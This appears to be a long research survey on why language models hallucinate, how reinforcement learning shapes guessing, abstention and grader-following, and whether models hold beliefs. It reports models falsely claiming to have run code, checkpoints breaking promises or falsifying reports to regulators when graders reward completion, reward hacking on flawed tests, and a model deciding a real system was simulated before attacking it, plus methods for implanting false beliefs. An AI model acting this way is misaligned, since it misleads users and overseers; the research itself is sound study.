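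Kalai and colleagues showed this conflict on SimpleQA's obscure questions, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four models gave fewer false answers but also fewer correct ones, so a leaderboard that counts only accuracy would have ranked the more reliable versions lower. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, and would have scored higher by never answering.

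Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found even less response to such instructions. They told 11 models about penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers to school mathematics problems, and the models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only with more than 99% confidence. Models kept guessing despite the stated penalty in both experiments, but they may have abstained less in this one because a model has more reason to doubt an obscure date than its answer to a school problem.

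### Guessing in models with more reinforcement learning

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini drew attention to the problem because these reasoning models gave more false answers than their predecessor, o1, on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. A few months later, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of research by Kalai and colleagues, compared o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. The last column assumes that the percentages on both tests are shares of all questions.

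| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 99% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 33% |

On PersonQA, o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 but abstained much less often. OpenAI gave o3 far more reinforcement learning than o1, so the rise in hallucination fits the argument about guessing. However, the models differ in other ways, and OpenAI said it did not know the cause.

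The SimpleQA comparison shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model guess. o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini are both reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, but o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%. The newer model's accuracy was 2 percentage points lower, and it made about a third as many errors. More than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

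Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, tried to compare models with and without large-scale reinforcement learning, including DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The reasoning models hallucinated more on three benchmarks. But in four of the six pairs, the reasoning model had learned by imitating R1's written solutions, so its errors can't be attributed to reinforcement learning on that model. One benchmark also asked models to pick the correct one of two answers with no option to abstain, so a wrong choice there is an ordinary error. Li and Ng took 200 questions from this benchmark that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to faulty reasoning steps.

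Mohamadi and colleagues also report that RLVR makes models worse at abstaining than their base models. They base this partly on other studies, and their own tests compare the 11 models only as finished models. Experiments that train copies of one model with different rewards provide better-controlled evidence.

### How far current models differ

The model that got 68 questions right and 22 wrong is Claude Fable 5.1. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools and are told in the prompt to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A model that guesses is therefore also disregarding an instruction.

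The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the penalty rule with λ = 1. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on the current version.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |

Artificial Analysis publishes Gemini's hallucination rate and net score, which imply the other two figures. For Fable, it publishes accuracy and net score. Another Gemini model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A low rate alone doesn't prove knowledge, since a model that never answered would score 0%.

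Fable finds the right answer more often, but Gemini is much better at declining to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. If a wrong answer loses more than about half the points a right one gains, Gemini scores higher. With a penalty of 3, Gemini would still score over 40, while Fable would score 2. Their developers say little about how they trained these models, but both have almost certainly had extensive reinforcement learning, so the amount of such training can't explain a gap between 11% and 69%. The gap more likely comes from what the training rewards.

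Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested had net scores above zero in November 2025. The highest was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus. Scores are much higher now, even though the current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy. Fable scores higher than Claude 4.1 Opus because it answers more questions correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly, which implies a hallucination rate of about 49%, lower than Fable's.

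The upgrade from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 shows the trade-off that Kalai and colleagues describe. On the benchmark's earlier version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. For every 100 questions, that is about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones. The net score did not change, but a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank Fable 5.1 higher.

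### The laptop that o3 did not have

Models also hallucinate about their own actions. In April 2025, the research organization Transluce reported on a pre-release version of o3 that had no tool for running code. The model sometimes claimed to have run a program on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the result into its answer. When a user found a wrong number, the model said it had copied the number incorrectly.

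The details of this story must come from human text, since programmers often write online that they ran something on their laptop, and reward functions don't include details like a MacBook. So the claim looks like a human author's habit that remained after reinforcement learning, much like the human biographies that other models sometimes invent. But Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models made such claims more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened the habit, though the two kinds of model differ in other ways.

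Rewarding only final answers could encourage false claims, because GRPO reinforces a false claim about running code on a laptop as much as the calculation that produced the result. This effect should average out if such claims are unrelated to success. But if a model has a code tool during training, answers that report running code will be right more often because the code did run, and training will make such reports more common. If developers later remove the tool, the model may keep making the reports. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether this happened with o3.

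Transluce suggested a further cause of hallucination. OpenAI removes a model's private reasoning from the conversation after each reply, so when a user asks how the model got its answer, the model no longer has a record of what it did, just as it has no record of a birthday that wasn't in its training data. People almost always remember what they did a minute earlier, so human text offers few examples of the honest answer, "I can't tell".

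Models therefore learned from human text to claim that they had run code, and a reward that never checked the claim gave them no reason to stop. To test whether the reward also made the claim more common, researchers could train two copies of a base model on the same coding problems, one with a code tool and one without, and then ask both copies and the base model about their work with no tool available. If the habit only survived training, all three should claim to have run code about equally often. If training with the tool strengthened the habit, the copy trained that way should make the claim most often.

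A reward can also depend on more than the final answer. Li and Ng have another language model compare each sentence of the reasoning with reference text. A supported sentence scores 1, an irrelevant one 0 and a contradicted one −1, and the average is added to the reward for a correct answer. Training then makes a contradicted sentence less likely even when the answer is correct. They report fewer hallucinations in Qwen and Llama models. To catch a model's false claim that it ran something on a laptop, the checker would need a log of what the model had run.

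### Rewarding "I don't know"

Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty rule into the training reward. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B with different penalties λ on logic puzzles in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth. With λ = 0, the model hardly ever abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. With λ = 1, it was wrong less than 2% of the time and abstained selectively, on about 60% of the harder puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones.

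But with λ = 20, the model abstained on every puzzle. GRPO-style training can't easily recover from this, because a group of answers with equal rewards produces no update. The λ = 1 model could solve some of the puzzles it abstained on. When the researchers asked it again each time it abstained, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Its abstentions seem to depend partly on whether a particular line of reasoning worked out.

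Each of these copies learned one fixed penalty. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a single model that could adjust to any threshold. They first stated a random threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty to match. But the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and refused too often even when errors carried no penalty. They then had the model state its confidence, and a program withheld any answer whose confidence fell below the user's threshold. Averaging the penalty rule over all thresholds gives a squared-error reward like Damani and colleagues'.

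Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on mathematics alone and then tested it on SimpleQA.

| SimpleQA | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Right decisions at a 50% threshold | 14% | 54% |

A decision counts as right if the model gives a correct answer with at least 50% confidence or withholds a wrong one. The model learned no new facts, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably better than before. Some of what it learned about when to have low confidence in its mathematical answers therefore seems to carry over to facts it was never trained on.

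This skill transferred only in part, though Wu and colleagues describe it as transferable. About 94% of the model's answers were wrong, so never answering would have been the right decision about 94% of the time. Judging from the table, the model would still have given a confident false answer to 40–46% of the questions, down from 80–86%.

The penalty for misplaced confidence may not explain all of the improvement either. On a set of hard mathematics problems, ordinary training for correct answers raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the version trained to state its confidence. Wu and colleagues report no SimpleQA result for the version with ordinary training, so we don't know how much of the improvement on factual questions came from rewarding accurate statements of uncertainty.

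## When outputs follow the grader instead of the world

Developers can reward correct answers, honest confidence or well-judged abstention, but in each case the facts affect the reward only through a grader's verdict. A model could therefore learn to predict the verdict, which differs from both tracking the world and imitating an author. If an answer key is right on 97 of 100 questions, a model that always gives the true answer scores 97, while one that always predicts the key scores 100.

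This advantage exists only when a model can predict the errors, which it can't do with random typing mistakes. If a grader regularly prefers confident wording, a model that learns this can score higher on every question. Scoring well is also a simple goal that applies to every training task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives this as a reason to expect such goals, and includes closely related ones, such as wanting to be deployed. A model with any of these goals would usually have reason to follow the grader.

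### Why ordinary tests fail

One test is to make the request conflict with the grader. Højmark and colleagues asked a late training checkpoint of o3 for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

An odd number would have been much weaker evidence, because a model that cares only about its score can pass by guessing that the test rewards loyalty to users. In a similar test, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 also recognized such a conflict as a test and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

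Reading the model's reasoning can miss some of this behavior. On tests designed to reveal it, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at one in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came without any mention of a grader.

This is why Højmark and colleagues turned to fine-tuning on invented documents. Their first documents described only one party's preference, and this failed for a different reason. They had trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents in which EU law required a compact way of building lists. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the compact style. Similarly, a model that learns only the grader's preferences might infer that users share them.

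### Two copies with opposite documents

The comparison of two copies outlined earlier solves this problem by setting the grader against another party. For a feature f, such as the compact list style, the grader gap is

gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, other party opposes it) − rate of f (preferences swapped)

If the first copy uses the compact style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is +40 percentage points. A model that follows the other party has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero.

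Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, including news articles and company memos. The documents described what each party preferred but never showed a model complying, because the copies might then have imitated that model. The features were three matters of Python style with no right answer. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from the part of o3's reinforcement learning that targeted capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap against each of the three other parties grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps among those three parties changed much less. The trend was uneven, with no clear increase on a set of standard programming exercises.

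Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model needed a certain tool to finish a programming task, but to get the necessary access it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

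| What the grader rewards, according to the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

Switching from the honesty documents to the task-completion documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one. The switch also had a much larger effect at the late checkpoint in a second test, where the model faced penalties unless it falsified a report to regulators.

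The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it trained on any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents made it dishonest. Training on the other documents caused the large change. The checkpoint then kept its promise 91% of the time, even though those documents described the leadership as wanting the task done at any cost.

Reward hacking also increased the grader gap. Redwood Research had used RLVR to train a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks with flawed tests, and the model learned to pass them without solving the problems. On the list style, its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so a memorized trick can't easily explain the increase. But training rewarded these models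 for cheating, and training with sound tests might not have the same effect.

### Could the late checkpoint just remember more?

The late checkpoint mentioned the documents in its reasoning more often than the early one, so its larger gap might come from better recall. Højmark and colleagues point out that the gaps between other parties hardly grew, but that doesn't rule out better recall. Suppose documents about the grader shift behavior by 2 units, and documents about users or the leadership by 1 unit each. The gap between the grader and users is then 1, and the gap between users and the leadership is 0. If better recall doubles every effect, the first gap rises to 2 and the second stays at 0, which is roughly the pattern they found.

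Their better reply is that the average gap on coding style still grew when they counted only responses whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The probability that it grew was at least 99.7% against each party. But on ten of the tests, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses.

To check the method, they also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified which party each copy had been trained to please. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly, perhaps because the original model already did. The evidence that the late checkpoint follows the grader is therefore good, but the evidence that reinforcement learning steadily increases this tendency is weaker because it comes from a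 single training run.

### A grader is part of the world

To follow a grader, a model has to represent what the grader rewards and work out which output would earn the reward. The grader is part of the world, so these results are evidence that reinforcement learning can lead a model to represent its situation and act on that representation. We would expect this less from a model that only imitated authors.

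The same results are evidence against the idea that such training makes outputs true. In the regulatory test, both copies of the model had the same readings to report and differed only in what they had learned about the two parties' preferences. If the reported numbers change with the grader's preference while the readings stay the same, the outputs follow the grader instead of the readings. A model could know the correct readings and still report false ones.

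The study measured only behavior, but Højmark and colleagues cite evidence about a model's internal representations from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5. Probes showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit their graders. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward, so the model was using that representation.

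The distinction between following a grader and imitating an author is also less sharp than it looks. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, nostalgebraist (2026) points out that every prompt comes from some real process, and that whoever wrote a task may well intend to grade it. A model that infers a grader from the wording of a task is making the kind of inference that a base model makes about an author. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to use that inference to score well instead of to predict the next words.

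None of these tests asked ordinary factual questions, so we don't know whether the late checkpoint would misstate the median of a list or claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon after learning that a grader rewards those answers.

### Reasons and excuses

A competing view is that models write about graders because it helps justify what training has already taught them to do. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) gives this view some support. When a prompt set goals that conflicted with a model's earlier rewards, the model increasingly wrote reasoning that justified the rewarded behavior, although training had not rewarded the reasoning itself. In the online discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, one participant describes models performing "mental gymnastics" to conclude that developers wanted a misaligned action.

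OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) found that o3 reasoned more about graders and oversight as its capabilities training went on, even in a test where its reasoning did not get longer. In another test, o3 had the option of giving a safety board a false copy of its answers to a survey. Its mentions of oversight and reward increased during training, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. This suggests that what o3 wrote about oversight and reward did not determine its actions, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the reasons for such actions can't be read directly from the written reasoning.

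Talk of graders can't be only an excuse, however, because the experiment with opposite documents compared the copies' actions. If the late checkpoint had decided to break its promise before inventing a reason, both copies should have broken it about equally often. A weaker version of the competing view is still possible, in which training gave the model a habit of finishing tasks that it drops when it can no longer justify the habit. This would explain why the documents that favored task completion barely changed the late checkpoint's behavior. It explains the coding results less well, because the models took up arbitrary styles and had no obvious prior habit to justify.

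Nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to what a grader seems to want, but distinguishes this from fixed habits that rewards leave behind. A model that keeps using a stock phrase after a user objects is following a habit, since a model adapting to the user would stop. In nostalgebraist's experience, the problems in everyday use are mostly habits, and models pursue a score mainly when a task looks graded. A model that nostalgebraist gave a numerical score to improve exploited flaws in the score, but it used better judgment when given the same criteria as written guidance. These are one user's impressions, and a commenter notes that graded tasks also tend to be long runs with little supervision, which could be why models behave differently on them.

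Later training can also change how much a model reasons about graders. The released o3 scored lower than the two checkpoints in *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, probably because it had also received safety training. In the regulatory test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that talk of graders and oversight fell from 55% of samples at the late checkpoint to 3% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95% to under 1%. They can't yet tell whether the model had become honest for better reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. But in a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, such talk rose from 24% to 55%.

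### How far graders can depart from the facts

If a model does follow its grader, its outputs will be only as true as the grader's verdicts.

| Grader | What it checks | Main ways it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step from a formal statement to its proof | The statement doesn't express the intended problem |
| Unit tests | What a program does on chosen inputs | The program fails on other inputs |
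| Answer key | Whether an answer matches a recorded one | The recorded answer is wrong, or the matching rule rejects a correct answer |
| Judging model | Whether another model accepts the answer | The judge accepts a wrong answer that is convincing |

A proof checker leaves the least room for error because it rejects invalid steps however they are worded. The statements to be proved can still be flawed, but people can inspect them before training. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were trivially true, and others were impossible to prove.

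Unit tests actually run a program, but only on the inputs somebody chose. When researchers gave HumanEval's problems 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%. But a model doesn't always learn to exploit such gaps. In one training run, weak tests raised the reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on separate problems. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps.

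Answer keys tend to reject correct answers, while judging models tend to accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a rule that compared answers with the key rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A judging model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. By the measure J used earlier, the rule scores about 0.90 and the judge about 0.50. Both scores are well above zero, but a judge's errors often depend on how an answer is written, which the model being trained can learn to control. Four judging models accepted answers with no real content at average rates ranging from 6% to 81%.

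Answer keys do well in this comparison partly because the key for MATH-500 is mostly right. A rule that matches answers perfectly enforces the key's wrong answers as strictly as its right ones. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

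A judge may also become less reliable as the model it grades improves. One judge that worked without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. Nine frontier judges provided about as much independent information as two. When researchers trained models against judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the models learned to write answers that also fooled a stronger judge used to check the results.

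## What follows for a model's beliefs

One broken promise isn't enough to show that the late o3 checkpoint believed the grader would reward it, because a belief affects more than a single action. Somebody who believes that a bridge is unsafe will say so when asked, avoid the bridge and plan trips around it. If outcome feedback gave a model states that work like this and are mostly true, that would be strong evidence that such feedback moves the model toward modeling the world.

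### What would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the network, in a state that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They set four standards, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know.
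- Coherence: it gives the same verdict on paraphrases and the opposite verdict on a negation.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way for cities, medicine and arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on it, so that changing the state changes the output in a fitting way.

A probe's accuracy alone can be misleading. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that classified over 80% of common facts correctly. When they added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Even a probe that handles negation may be detecting what most people believe instead of what is true, because the two agree on most of the settled facts available for testing it.

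Herrmann and Levinstein argue that training a network only to predict doesn't rule out its having beliefs. They point out that evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them reproduce. The same reasoning applies to a network trained to earn reward, but it shows only that such a network could have beliefs.

### Whose beliefs they would be

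A model can play a geologist in one conversation and a flat-earther in the next, so it isn't obvious whether beliefs would belong to the network or to the character it plays. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the network has none and that its characters only appear to have them. They describe a game in which a chatbot "thinks of" an object and a player tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because the network had never settled on one.

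Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) sets a further condition, that a believer must be able to revise its beliefs about the world in response to evidence from it. A language model by itself only predicts sequences, and the paper treats a larger system, such as one that can consult Wikipedia, as a separate question. A coding agent that runs a test, sees it fail and changes its program comes closer to meeting the condition than a base model does. Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) adds that the idea of belief is "bound up with behaviour".

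The philosopher David Chalmers sets aside whether any of this is real belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a Simons Foundation seminar, he attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the model or the hardware. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret it as behaving as though it believes it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's concession that this standard is easy to meet, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map would qualify. Congdon objects that one prompt asking a model to play a villain can invert its quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions tied to a context than a state of mind.

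Marks and colleagues attribute beliefs to the Assistant character. A test for such a belief only has to check that it holds while the model is playing the Assistant, but a test for a belief of the network should also check that it persists when the model plays other characters.

### From rewards to beliefs

The case that outcome feedback produces beliefs can be put in three premises:

1. Outcome feedback selects outputs for being right.
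2. One internal state produces the right outputs across many contexts.
3. A state that is mostly right and guides outputs across many contexts is belief-like.

The third premise mostly restates Herrmann and Levinstein's standards but leaves out coherence. The first premise is safe to assume when a computer runs the code, but not when the answer key contains common mistakes or the model has learned to pass the tests with incorrect code.

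The second premise is the weakest. In its favor, Yang and colleagues found that rewarding some factual answers also improved others. But the tic-tac-toe model played much better without encoding more strategy, Che and colleagues' agents learned to predict the results of actions without changing which actions they chose, and some code models encoded the right digit but wrote a wrong one. Selecting for correct outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that a single internal state produces them.

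### A truth direction that survives post-training

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a state before and after post-training. The researchers showed models simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in, and used them to compute a "truth direction" with the same method others used to compute persona vectors.

Post-training hardly changed this direction in Llama-3.1-8B. On six sets of statements, a probe built from the base model's direction classified the chat model's activations about as well as the chat model's own probe, differing by at most 4 percentage points. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also moved the chat model's "true" or "false" verdicts by 66% to 90% of the largest possible shift, compared with 62% to 88% for the chat model's own direction.

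The same method can detect changes from post-training. Removing the chat model's direction for refusing requests cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's refusal direction left them at 95%. So post-training changed how the model represents refusal but mostly preserved how it represents truth.

This is good evidence of accuracy and some evidence of use, although the steering tests only asked the model to label statements. It also means the state existed before any reward. Du and colleagues didn't test any reasoning models trained with RLVR, so we don't know whether long training on outcomes would change the direction.

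*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by Joshi and colleagues that models group the writers of their training text into truthful and untruthful personas. If so, a truth direction might encode whether a reliable writer would write the sentence, rather than whether the sentence is true. For settled facts, the two readings predict the same thing.

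### Playing Darwin

If a model has beliefs of its own, they should not change when it role-plays someone who disagrees. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with 15 historical personas, including Darwin. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that people of the time believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. They scored the statements with truth probes, on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones.

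They also presented each claim as the model's own statement, told the model that many experts disagree, and recorded whether it defended the claim. They asked another question to check whether the model would reason from the claim. For comparison, they used harmful medical advice to produce emergent misalignment in one model and tested it on other false statements, including denials of historical atrocities. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

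| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a persona's answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The deeper character training taught the model to prefer in-character answers over its own, and then to describe itself as the character. In emergent misalignment, the shift was largest for statements about atrocities and very small for neutral ones.

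A model that has only learned to answer as Darwin therefore mostly keeps its own internal distinction between true and false, and usually gives up Darwin's errors when challenged. That partly answers Congdon, because turning a model into a different character can reverse which claims it writes as true without reversing which ones it represents as true. But the deeper training made the model defend its character's errors about as often as the misaligned model defended falsehoods, even though the shift in the probe was less than half as large, so neither measurement can substitute for the other.

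The probe is also an imperfect measure of belief. After the model was trained on a persona's answers, the old errors scored 0.43 on the scale, which implies they scored about 0.38 before training. They probably scored that high because they sound plausible, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may partly measure plausibility.

### Beliefs implanted with false documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give models new beliefs. They chose 24 false claims, ranging from claims about recent events that a model could not know about to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, they trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated it as true and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Højmark and colleagues later used a similar method.

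One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. If a model believed this, it should use 450°F in code for a smart oven and allow for hotter ovens when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Slocum and colleagues tested both kinds of inference. They also challenged the models by telling them they had been trained on something false, asking them to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

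The trained models used most of the claims in new tasks and maintained them under pressure, though they often dropped the most absurd ones. Up to about 1,200 tokens of critical thinking made little difference in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. A model given a persuasive prompt also used the claims, but often dropped them when challenged.

Ordinary truth probes could not separate these two cases, because they classified most claims as true whether the claims came from documents or from a prompt. Prompting may have had a larger effect here than in role-play because a prompt that argues for a claim gives the model evidence, while a prompt to be Darwin only describes a character.

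The researchers therefore built a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to tell them apart, testing each probe on a claim left out of its training. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. When a probe catches a false claim, it may be detecting some quirk of the artificial documents rather than the model's disbelief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes such traces and reports that mixing unrelated text in with the documents reduces the traces but also affects how far the model goes along with the false claim.

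These models learned false claims from prediction alone and passed most tests for belief. So belief-like states don't require outcome feedback, and finding one isn't evidence that the model tracks the world. To add anything to this, outcome feedback would have to make a model's beliefs more accurate or make the model rely on them more.

Some of the implanted beliefs also depended on the context. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Sutradhar and Roger created this dependence deliberately in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in a special tag. When they then put new false claims in the tag, the model acted on them without mentioning the tag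 in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% before training.

They also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's middle layers as it answered. When the tag held a false claim, such words appeared in the original model's activations but hardly at all in the trained model's. When challenged repeatedly, however, the trained model gave up its claims more often than models trained on a single claim. A model can therefore learn to treat a claim as true when a particular cue is present, even if not very firmly.

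### Beliefs that pay

*RL creates split personas*, a 2026 online post, argues that reinforcement learning encourages this kind of dependence because it rewards a model for acting on whatever belief is useful in an environment, true or not. The author accepts that post-training strengthens the Assistant persona, but thinks that enough reinforcement learning also teaches the model to adopt the persona most likely to earn reward in each context. A persona here includes beliefs about the situation as well as values.

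If a coding environment rewards cheating, training in it makes cheating more acceptable to the model everywhere, with an additional effect specific to similar environments. Other training counteracts the general effect but leaves much of the specific one in place.

The post's main example comes from an Anthropic report on hacking incidents. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognize the authorities that had issued the security certificates. The certificates were genuine. The author describes training environments that would encourage this conclusion:

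- The model can hack the real internet, and doing so can earn reward.
- Earning the reward legitimately is harder.
- Hacking the real internet never costs reward.

In such environments, concluding "this is a simulation" never lowers a model's reward, even when the conclusion is false, and the model gains nothing by concluding that the internet is real and holding back. After enough training, the model might still judge an environment sensibly when a user asks about it, but conclude that the same environment is simulated when it has a task to finish there.

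A well-behaved model would learn a false belief rather than decide to do harm because it almost never writes that it will now attack a real system, which leaves training little to reinforce. It is more likely to write that the system is simulated, and that leads to the same reward. The author adds that always acting on the most useful belief for the situation is an optimal strategy for earning reward. Having correct beliefs and acting on them well is also optimal, but reinforcement learning may find the first strategy more easily.

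If this is right, the second premise fails. The network would have one state for answering questions and another for rewarded work, and perhaps only the first would be true. The post reports no new experiments, and its author calls the idea far from proven. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest a competing explanation, in which a single persona works out what each grader will reward. But the inverse cube law and the tagged claims show that a network can treat the same statement differently in different contexts, which is the part of the argument that might have seemed implausible.

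### When the useful belief is the true one

In many tasks, a false belief is useless. A model that is wrong about the running total in a loop will get the program's output wrong and won't be rewarded, whatever persona it adopts. Useful beliefs are more often true under three conditions.

To correct a model's belief, training environments that look alike to the model must differ in the relevant fact. If all coding environments are simulated and all chats are real, for example, a model can hold a separate belief for each and never lose reward.

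Errors must also be costly. Suppose that hacking earns 0.9 on average and the legitimate route 0.3, and that hacking a real system incurs a penalty c. A model that could always recognize the real internet would do better to hold back there if c is above 0.6. But suppose it judges correctly only 90% of the time, so that it sometimes holds back in simulations too and loses 0.6 each time. If a share p of environments is real, using its judgment beats always concluding "simulation" only if

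0.9 · p · (c − 0.6) > 0.1 · (1 − p) · 0.6

| Share of environments that are real | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | above 0.67 |
| 10% | above 1.2 |
| 1% | above 7.2 |

If real systems are rare in training, the penalty for mistaking one for a simulation has to be many times larger than the reward for a successful hack. The post's author doubts that developers have any environments that penalize hacking the real internet. Penalizing hacks in a safe imitation of the internet would not solve the problem, because it would teach the model to conclude falsely that the imitation is real. For beliefs about whether a system is real, developers may do better to reward caution whenever the model can't tell.

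Finally, developers can score the model's confidence. Herrmann and Levinstein thought that scoring rules, which pay people for honest probabilities, could not reveal a language model's beliefs because a model can't receive payment. Calibration rewards avoid this problem by changing the model's weights instead. A model could state the probability that its environment is real, and training could score that probability against the developers' records. The scoring would have to happen during the task, because scoring answers to separate questions would train only the state the model is in when it answers questions. Even then, the model might state an honest probability but act on a different assumption, unless the reward for its actions also depends on whether the environment is real.

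### Asking a model and reading its activations

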